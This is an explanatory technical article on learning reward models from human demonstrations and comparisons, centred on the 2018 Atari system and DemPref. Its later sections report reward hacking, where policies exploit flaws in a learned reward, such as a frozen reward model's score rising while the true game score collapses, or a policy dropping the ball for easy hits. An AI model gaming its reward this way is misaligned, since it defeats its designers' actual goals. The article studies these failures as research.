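# Training reward models on demonstrations and preferences, and what goes wrong when experts conflict

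## What do demonstrations and comparisons each tell a learner?

A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. Engineers train one when they want a machine to do something that people can easily recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as driving considerately or answering a question well. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

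People provide the data for a reward model, mostly as demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person called the expert (or a program standing in for one) does the task while the machine records it. In a comparison, also called a preference, a person called the annotator looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The expert and the annotator may be the same person. Many systems use both kinds of data, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the standard order as demonstrations first, then fine-tuning with comparisons.

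### A robot, a rug and three routes

In a small example adapted from a grid world in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a robot stands at the door of a room and has to reach a charger on the far side, with a rug in between. At each step, the robot is in a situation (the square it occupies) and takes an action (a move to a neighbouring square). The whole sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a clip. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

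Suppose the robot has only three possible trajectories. "Around" skirts the rug and reaches the charger, "Across" reaches it by crossing two squares of rug, and "Short" stops beside the rug without reaching the charger. The owner's true reward is 3 points for reaching the charger and minus 1 for each rug square crossed, so the trajectories earn 3, 1 and 0. The robot isn't given these values and has to infer them from what the owner does or says.

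### Two uses of a demonstration

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to imitate them by behavioural cloning. The engineer trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, without using a reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that an imitator can match the human's performance but cannot significantly exceed it. If the owner, in a hurry, cuts across the rug one time in nine, a perfect clone will do so just as often, because nothing in its training marks the crossing as a mistake.

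Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer the reward that the expert was pursuing. A reinforcement learner can then maximise that reward without having to copy the expert's mistakes, perhaps in a room where the furniture has been moved. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, including the expert's.

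Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity through a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions that fit the data, choose the one that commits itself to least beyond them. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a trajectory τ the probability

$$P(\tau \mid r) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(r(\tau'))}$$

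where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and the sum runs over every possible trajectory. Each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. For the owner's rewards of 3, 1 and 0 the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the formula predicts Around 84% of the time, Across 11% and Short 4%.

The learner runs this calculation backwards to find the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Suppose the owner demonstrates Around once. That demonstration has a probability of 0.84 under the true reward, 0.49 under a reward that values the charger but ignores the rug, and 0.47 under one that penalises the rug but ignores the charger. This single demonstration is therefore evidence against both mistaken rewards.

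In practice, the reward puts weights on features of the behaviour (here, arrivals at the charger and rug squares crossed), and fitting adjusts these weights until the features' expected values under the model match their values in the demonstrations. Under the reward with no weight on the charger, the model gives the robot only a 53% chance of arriving there. The expert did arrive, so fitting raises the charger's weight.

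Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy with the same expected features earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Matching therefore guarantees that the learner does as well as the expert, but no better. To beat the expert, the learner has to maximise the inferred reward outright, which helps only if the model was right to treat the expert's departures from that reward as random mistakes. Gleave and Toyer also warn that the simple formula is biased towards risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Maximum causal entropy, the version now in general use, counts only the randomness in the choice of action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) is a recent example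 of its use.

The sum over all trajectories is easy to compute for three routes but infeasible for a robot arm. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the sum by training a second network, the discriminator, against the policy. For each step of behaviour, the discriminator estimates the probability D that it came from the expert and not from the current policy. The reward for that step is log D − log(1 − D), which is about 1.4 when the discriminator is 80% sure of the expert and −1.4 when it is 80% sure of the policy. The policy trains on this reward and produces new behaviour, and the discriminator trains again. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 50% and the reward is zero everywhere. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, therefore produces a good policy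 but no usable reward. Fu and colleagues built the discriminator as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where π is the policy's own probability of the action, so that the learned function f retains the reward information after training. With trained programs as experts, their method did about as well as the earlier one on ordinary imitation and far better when the environment changed after training. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still describes adversarial IRL in these terms, and adds that it can require a lot of computation.

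### Learning from comparisons alone

For comparisons the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that an annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(r(1))}{\exp(r(1)) + \exp(r(2))}$$

or, put differently, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two rewards. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

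With the owner's rewards, Around beats Across with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. To fit a reward model, the engineer minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's answer. The loss is 0.13 if the owner picks Around and 2.13 if the owner picks Across. In the second case, training makes a large adjustment to narrow the gap between the two rewards. An answer of "equally good" counts as half of each choice.

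Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training system on this loss without using demonstrations. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and improves against the current reward model, the system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips for a person to compare, and it refits the reward model to all the answers so far. Because people sometimes err even when the choice is obvious, the model includes a 10% chance that any answer is random.

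With 700 human answers per task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, it improved substantially on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The evidence is limited because each result with human feedback comes from a single run. More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers answered in under an hour. Nobody had a reward function for a backflip, and demonstrating one by controlling the robot by hand would be very difficult.

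People also had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Bits, skill and coverage

A choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and less if the learner could have guessed the answer. Christiano and colleagues' annotators took three to five seconds over an average query, so they could provide at most about a thousand bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues put the actual figure at a few hundred. A demonstration picks one trajectory from many. On a grid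 with four possible moves at each step, a ten-step route is one of about a million sequences, so it could in principle carry up to 20 bits.

An expert giving a demonstration has to be able to do the task, whereas an annotator comparing results only has to recognize a good one. Robot arms with many joints are hard to operate, and a clumsy demonstration doesn't accurately show what the expert wanted. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead the learner. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

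Demonstrations also cover only the situations the expert encountered. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has learned to merge from a few examples with ordinary drivers and then meets an aggressive one. The demonstrations don't include that case, so copying them causes an accident. Comparisons can cover any situation the policy reaches, but if an untrained policy only moves aimlessly near the door, the annotator spends the hour comparing failed attempts.

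### What neither source settles

Adding 10 points to all three routes doesn't change the probabilities in either formula, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The reward's offset is therefore arbitrary. Its scale is also arbitrary in practice, because both formulas usually include a rationality coefficient β that multiplies the reward and expresses how consistently the person chooses. An owner who picks Around over Across 88 times in 100 could have a reward gap of 2 with β = 1, or a gap of 20 with β = 0.1. An owner who picks Around every time reveals only that the gap is positive. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. rescale the learned reward to a fixed mean and spread. With one reward and episodes of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't justify adding different people's rewards as though they were in the same units.

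Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data. One example is potential shaping. If a robot receives a bonus for entering a square and loses the same amount on leaving, its best route stays the same, so no number of demonstrations in that room can show whether the bonus exists. The bonus can matter in a different room, which is why Fu and colleagues worked to remove it. The theorems also imply that if annotators err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and β is known, unlimited comparisons determine the reward, including its scale, more precisely than unlimited demonstrations do. The case for adding demonstrations to comparisons is then mostly that people have limited time and an untrained policy visits few places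 worth judging. Skalse and colleagues caution that real human data rarely fit the assumed model, so these results describe an ideal case.

### One formula for both

The two formulas look alike because they are the same formula with different menus. Jeon and colleagues made this into a general account, reward-rational choice, which treats any piece of human feedback as a noisy choice c from a set of options C:

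$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

For a comparison, C holds the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, C holds every trajectory that the person could have performed. (For feedback such as spoken instructions, a further function translates each option into trajectories.) If the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward is given, the learner can multiply their probabilities. Here is the result for the rug room after one demonstration of Around and one comparison that favours Around over Across, starting from equal belief in the three candidate rewards:

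| Candidate reward | Demonstration | Comparison | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values charger, penalises rug | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 53% |
| Values charger only | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Penalises rug only | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 29% |

The comparison cannot distinguish the first reward from the third, because both routes end at the charger. A further comparison in which the owner prefers Around to Short would raise the probability of the first reward to 62%. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to ask for early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were the most informative later.

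Brown and colleagues observe that treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours makes computation very hard when there are many behaviours and the reward is a neural network. Researchers also have to guess what the demonstrator's options were, because nobody sees the ones the demonstrator considered and rejected.

A stronger assumption is that every factor of the product has the same reward, r. When Jeon and colleagues combine feedback using reward-rational choice, they assume that it comes from one person with one reward, or from several people who share it, and they treat every inconsistency as noise. If demonstrators have different goals, no single r describes them all, but the multiplication still produces an answer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems have several stakeholders, and say that combining their preferences ethically is an open problem.

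## How did the 2018 Atari system combine them, and what did demonstrations add?

Reward-rational choice treats demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about a single reward. But in the system that Ibarz and colleagues built in 2018 to play Atari games, demonstrations mainly teach the policy how to play, while the reward model learns from comparisons which behaviour to score highly. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this system as the example of a policy that starts with behavioural cloning and improves through preferences, but criticises its multi-stage training as complex.

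### A policy that never forgets the expert

The policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each of the 18 joystick actions. An action's Q-value is the total reward the player can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting slightly less. The policy nearly always picks the action with the highest Q-value. In ordinary training, each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the value of the best next action.

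Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, showed how to start this process from recordings of a human player. The difficulty is that a recording shows only the actions the expert took, so the network's values for all the other actions are arbitrary. Because each estimate depends on the best next action, one baseless high value spreads backwards to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues therefore added a large-margin loss:

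$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here, s is the situation and a_E is the expert's action. The margin ℓ is zero for the expert's action and a fixed positive number for every other action (1 in the Atari system). Suppose the network values "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 2.5, and the expert went left. The loss is (2.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when the network values "left" at least 1 higher than any other action.

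This formula does not include a reward. Throughout training, the loss pushes the system to rank the expert's action highest, even if the reward model favours another. The system stores its experience in a replay buffer and samples from it to learn. New experience eventually replaces old, but the demonstrations stay permanently, and the system gives them extra priority when sampling.

Hester and colleagues argue that the policy has to keep using the expert's data after pretraining. An earlier method that only filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start did worse in both games where they compared the two. Brown, Ek and Mullins warn that a learner trained on demonstrations first may later forget whatever only the demonstrations contained. Storing the demonstrations permanently also addresses this problem, but it keeps pulling the policy towards the expert, however well or badly the expert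 plays.

### The training protocol

Training runs through these steps:

1. The expert plays several episodes of the game.
2. The policy trains on the recordings for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and produces small random numbers, so the useful signal comes from imitation.
3. The policy plays the game, and the system picks pairs of clips at random from the result. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
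4. The annotator compares 500 pairs and can also answer "equally good" or "cannot compare". The system discards pairs with the last answer.
5. As an option, the system generates another 1,000 comparisons from the demonstrations without asking the annotator.
6. The reward model trains on all these comparisons for 50,000 batches.
7. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. The Q-learning part of its loss needs a reward for every recorded step, and the reward model can now supply one.
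8. The main loop begins. It runs the three processes from Christiano and colleagues' system in turn, with 100,000 steps of play each time, and repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The system therefore pretrains the policy on demonstrations twice, but it never trains the reward model to imitate anything. Rohin Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the paper that the demonstrations train the reward model through Hester and colleagues' algorithm. That algorithm actually trains the policy. The reward model receives demonstrations directly only in the optional fifth step. They also affect it indirectly, because a policy that imitates the expert produces the first clips the annotator sees.

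Ibarz and colleagues tried to connect the policy and the reward model more closely, because both networks have to learn to process the same screen and training each from scratch seemed wasteful. But training became unstable when they copied weights from the policy to the reward model or made the two share weights. They also asked for comparisons between pairs of demonstration clips, so that the reward model would be trained on more of the game, but this made no difference to performance.

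### Automatic labels

The system labels the comparisons in the fifth step automatically. It matches each clip from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration clip as better. Each pair contains two clips, so this yields 1,000 labels. On the longest schedule, these make up about one in eight of all the comparisons the reward model receives.

Ibarz and colleagues note the similarity to generative adversarial imitation learning. Unlike that method, the Atari system makes these labels only once, by comparing demonstrations with the policy's first attempts, and then adds human or simulated comparisons. The rule assumes that any moment of the expert's play is better than any moment of the policy's early play. This will sometimes be false, for example when the expert is walking down an empty corridor and the policy happens to score. If two experts wanted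 different things, the rule would rank both above the policy but wouldn't rank them against each other.

Researchers still generate preferences in related ways. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a method for robots that scores each clip by its progress through the task and discards pairs with nearly equal scores. The paper includes a warning that labels derived from a single demonstration can penalise a robot that completes the task in a different but equally valid way. This warning also applies to the Atari system.

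### Nine games and a simulated annotator

The researchers chose Atari because each game has a score. They hid the score from the policy and the reward model by blacking out that part of the screen, and used it afterwards to measure the policy's performance. Christiano and colleagues had already used six of the nine games. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are difficult because a player has to explore a long way before earning points.

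One expert game tester had recorded all the demonstrations, three to nine episodes per game, for an earlier study by Hester and colleagues. At the 15 steps per second that Ibarz and colleagues assume, this comes to 12 to 84 minutes of play. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. At 750 comparisons an hour, an annotator would need about nine hours for the longest schedule and an hour and a half for the shortest.

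In most experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game reward. Ibarz and colleagues ran each of these experiments three times. They also hired people with no experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips, but had only one run per game for analysing the resulting reward models.

The next table gives average scores. "Comparisons only" and "combined" both use 6,800 simulated comparisons, and "combined" also uses demonstrations and automatic labels. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, whose imitation learner served as the baseline. The last column gives their algorithm's scores with demonstrations and the real game reward.

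| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Combined | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | no figure | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
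| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation. In the abstract they claim seven out of nine. In the results section they report a win in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and in six games under every condition, including the shortest schedule. In the discussion they link the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons, so the counts may refer to different amounts of feedback, but they don't reconcile them. All the counts support the narrower conclusion that a modest number of comparisons improves greatly on imitation in most of these games.

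In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) found that the combined system outscored the best demonstration only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. They blame the large-margin loss for tying the policy to the expert's actions. That is plausible for Enduro, but it can't be the main problem in Q\*bert or Seaquest, where the policy fell far short of the expert even without demonstrations.

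In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface, which the policy never learned to do in any setup. The researchers had replaced the end-of-game signal with a small penalty, which the policy could outweigh by staying down and shooting more enemies. Comparisons didn't correct this, because an annotator gives the same answer when choosing 11 points over 10 as when choosing 100 over 10. The reward model therefore underrated the large bonus for bringing divers to the surface. Demonstrations averaging 74,374 points didn't fix the problem either.

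### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that most random pairs of clips contain none. The simulated annotator rates the two clips in such a pair as equally good, so the reward model learns very little about what the agent should aim for.

A better reward model would not have been enough without demonstrations. When Hester and colleagues trained a Q-network on the true game reward without demonstrations, it averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, because it almost never found a reward to learn from. With demonstrations, the averages rose to about 4,640 and 42,500. Hester and colleagues describe the demonstrations as working "in place of smarter exploration". With them, the policy reaches parts of the game where it can score points,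 and in the 2018 system this also gives the annotator clips worth comparing.

Automatic labels helped in the same kind of game, specifically Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, imitation alone did so well that training on the true reward barely matched it, and adding ordinary comparisons made the policy much worse. With automatic labels, the combined system scored 52,000, the best result of any method in the table. A likely reason is that every automatic label has a winner, whereas most of the simulated annotator's answers in this game were ties.

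In Hero, extra comparisons brought no improvement unless the policy also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, a policy with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than one with no demonstrations and the most comparisons. But the Q\*bert result depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had used one that updates the policy directly, without estimating Q-values. It scored 13,000 from 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the combined system's 14,000. On Beamrider it scored 10,000, more than twice the combined system's result. The evidence for demonstrations is therefore strongest in the games where the policy made no progress from comparisons alone.

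In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference. In Seaquest they may have done slight harm.

In the games where demonstrations helped, a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. But the researchers once blacked out the on-screen score in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the policy's own frames, and the policy's scores fell to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations.

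Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. To compare games, they scaled scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was the game's best result in any setup. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst game scored higher than the median game did with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The demonstrations took at most an hour and a half, and halving the comparisons saved four and a half hours, so adding demonstrations seems to save human time overall.

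A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, asked for a more direct test, in which people would spend the same extra time on either demonstrations or comparisons, but the paper doesn't include one. The quick saturation suggests that more recordings from the same expert would have added little, but recordings from other players might have been more useful.

### When the expert held the policy back

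The expert was not very good at Enduro, a driving game. The policy averaged 1,600 points without demonstrations and 1,200 with them. Extra comparisons raised the score only when no demonstrations were used. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations counteracted the feedback.

Hester and colleagues' results suggest that the large-margin loss was the cause. They trained their policies on the true reward, so a faulty reward model could not have been responsible, yet in Enduro their algorithm still averaged 1,930 with demonstrations and 2,200 without them.

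Ibarz and colleagues tried to weaken the pull toward the demonstrations by phasing out the large-margin loss during training. Performance improved in Enduro but dropped in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy depends on the demonstrations. An engineer choosing how long to keep the loss would therefore need to know beforehand whether the expert is worth following. In Atari, the engineer can judge this from the expert's score, but people also build reward models for tasks that have no score.

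A weak expert doesn't always harm the trained policy. The tester lost at Pong by 8 points on average and never won, yet the policy trained on those games won by 19, the same margin as without them. Pong needed very few simulated comparisons in any setup, so the reward signal may have been clear enough to outweigh poor demonstrations. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

In Breakout the harm came through the reward model. A good player digs a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks. The expert never did this, but the system automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the policy's, and performance fell when it used those labels. Breakout scores vary a lot from run to run, depending on whether the policy discovers tunnelling, so three runs are weak evidence for the size of the effect. A drop makes sense, though,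 since the labels rewarded a style of play that leaves out the best strategy.

Two reviewers questioned the decision to keep demonstrations in the buffer permanently. One described the problem that appeared in Enduro, where an annotator's preferences could lead to a good policy but poor demonstrations keep pulling it elsewhere. Shah similarly objects that demonstrations "override" the more accurate information in the comparisons. This surprised him because people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing, though he suspects that demonstrations needed this much influence for the policy to learn quickly. He would prefer a system that uses demonstrations as much as possible, detects when they conflict with the comparisons, and then follows the comparisons. He guesses that it would perform well in most Atari games. But the comparisons would have to be trustworthy, and in Private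 Eye they did more harm than the demonstrations.

### Human annotators and their theories of good play

People did better than the simulated annotator only in Beamrider. Their results were similar in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Part of the reason is that the annotators had their own ideas about good play. The researchers had told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, even though the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, whether or not the hit led to points. The policy learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit.

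The annotators also tried to encourage exploration by choosing clips in which the character seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy could collect reward by repeating the same fruitless movement. They found that demonstrations, which continue to the end of the route, gave the consistent guidance that human reward shaping lacked.

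Simple mistakes were a smaller problem. The human annotators gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time, measured against the game score. When the researchers added errors at these rates to the simulated annotator's answers, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. These errors therefore explain only part of that game's poor result with human feedback, and the annotators' dislike of dying explains another part.

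The gap between people and the simulated annotator affects how far the main results extend. One reviewer worried that the simulated annotator was just helping the system relearn the game's own reward, and wanted a comparison with training on the true reward. In the table, training on the true reward does better in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues reply in an appendix that the two kinds of training differ, because 6,800 comparisons cover less than 1% of the policy's steps. This is a fair point about the quantity of feedback, but it doesn't settle whether people would give feedback of the same quality as the simulated annotator's, and in three games they did not.

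### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a policy by itself. They froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new policy from scratch with no further comparisons. The new policy was not significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model was fully trained from the first step. It was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

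During these three failures, the reward predicted by the model rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The policy was reward hacking, meaning it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The learned rewards generally matched the game score well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment, and a policy can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong time. In the normal protocol, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and the annotator marks it down. Performance still sometimes dropped temporarily under that protocol, especially when the labels contained errors, but the researchers saw persistent hacking only when they froze the reward model.

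Later work found similar failures outside Atari. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed that a learned reward can work for the policy it was trained alongside but fail to train a new one. They tested this in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks. The severity of the failures depended on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories in its training data. They recommend regularly testing any learned reward by using it to retrain a policy from scratch.

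This failure doesn't always happen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same test for a method that uses feedback to correct an existing faulty reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

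## How can demonstrations pretrain the reward itself?

In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari system, the reward model starts by producing small random numbers, and the demonstrations mainly train the policy. An engineer can instead use demonstrations to estimate the reward before anyone answers a comparison. The two main ways to do this are to calculate how probable each possible reward is, given the demonstrations, and to train a neural network by IRL and then continue training it on comparisons.

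### A belief about the weights

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, took the probability approach and called their method DemPref. They wanted one person to be able to teach a robot arm in about half an hour, which ruled out thousands of comparisons. To manage with less data, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance:

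$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$$

Here Φ(τ) lists the trajectory's feature values and w lists the reward weights. In one task, a Fetch robot arm must reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. The features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, height above the table and distance from the box, so the robot has only three weights to learn. As a vector, w can have a length of at most 1, which limits the reward's scale.

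The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the allowed weights. Before any demonstrations, every set of weights is equally likely. After the demonstrations, the belief is

$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\tau_i)\right)$$

where the sum adds up the features of all the demonstrations and β_D is their rationality coefficient. At β_D = 0, the robot ignores the demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further, usually set it to 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons, so they treated demonstrations as very noisy. Because only the sum enters the formula, the demonstrations of two experts with opposite goals can cancel out.

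Each comparison then updates the belief by the same multiplication as in the rug room, using the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's answer.

The formula for b₀ leaves out the denominator of the maximum-entropy formula, even though this sum over all possible trajectories depends on the weights. In the rug room, after one demonstration of Around, the full formula assigns 47% to the true reward, 27% to the one that ignores the rug and 26% to the one that ignores the charger. Without the denominator, the beliefs become 49%, 49% and 2%. Around crosses no rug squares, so the rug's weight is multiplied by zero, and the robot learns nothing about the rug from the owner's detour.

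More demonstrations wouldn't solve this problem. As they accumulate, the belief settles on weights proportional to the demonstrations' total features, which may differ from the true weights even if the expert is perfect. A feature such as distance from an obstacle at least reflects that the expert kept away from it, but the result then depends on where the engineer sets the feature's zero point, which wouldn't matter in the full formula. A low β_D keeps the error small and leaves more of the correction to the comparisons.

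### Choosing the next question

DemPref needs fewer comparisons partly because it chooses each one for how much it could teach the robot. Palan and colleagues used an existing rule, volume removal, which picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison the robot is least able to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal choice under this rule. Both answers are then equally likely, but the robot learns nothing from either.

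They replaced it with information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{belief}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be when answering, averaged over the robot's belief. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the robot's belief implies that the person would firmly choose one trajectory, and the other half implies that they would firmly choose the other, the gain is 1 bit.

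The two rules can disagree even in the rug room. If the robot has seen one demonstration of Around and uses the full formula, it predicts that the owner will prefer Around to Across with probability 78%, and Around to Short with probability 83%. Volume removal selects the first question because its answer is less predictable. Information gain selects the second, which yields 0.18 bits compared with 0.11 for the first, because an owner who values the charger would answer it more confidently.

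In simulations with 100 random rewards per task, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both rules on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for the physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

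When the reward is complicated, a robot can still need hundreds of well-chosen questions to learn it. In a recent simulated test, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared how many questions a robot needed to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. The robot needed about 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a newer rule.

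### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives the robot at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that already has one can choose better questions.

The proof assumes that people demonstrate according to the noisy-choice model, that the robot selects questions by information gain, and that the demonstrations are passive, meaning the robot doesn't influence what the person shows. The result follows directly for a single question, but the proof doesn't fully establish it for a long series, because the robot picks the best next question without planning further ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this greedy approach has no performance guarantee.

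*APReL* (2021), a paper about a software library for this kind of learning, describes the theorem as proof that starting with demonstrations is optimal. This is true only of the order in which the robot receives demonstrations and preferences. The theorem doesn't show that a demonstration is worth the person's time, or that the robot's belief will be correct if the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

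The order also made little difference in practice. Bıyık and colleagues simulated one perfect demonstration and 15 questions in four tasks. The belief was consistently closer to the true reward when the demonstration came first, but only slightly. They used a single demonstration because the difference became very small with more. Leaving out the demonstration made learning significantly worse, especially during the first few questions.

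The same framework provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The engineer assigns each question a penalty, for the person's time for example, in the same units as information. The robot stops when no available question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues argue that no later question can be expected to do better, because questions tend to become less informative as the robot learns. They tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the rule stopped close to the best point.

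### How many questions one demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured the saving in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with the Fetch arm. A program with known weights provided the demonstrations and answered the questions. The researchers scored each belief by its average cosine similarity to the true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

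With one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot did as well as with no demonstration and 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions. Each result comes from eight runs.

Using three demonstrations instead of one helped in the landing task, helped only early in driving, and slowed learning in the reaching task, although three were still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights. That is plausible, but the missing denominator could have the same effect even with good demonstrations, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

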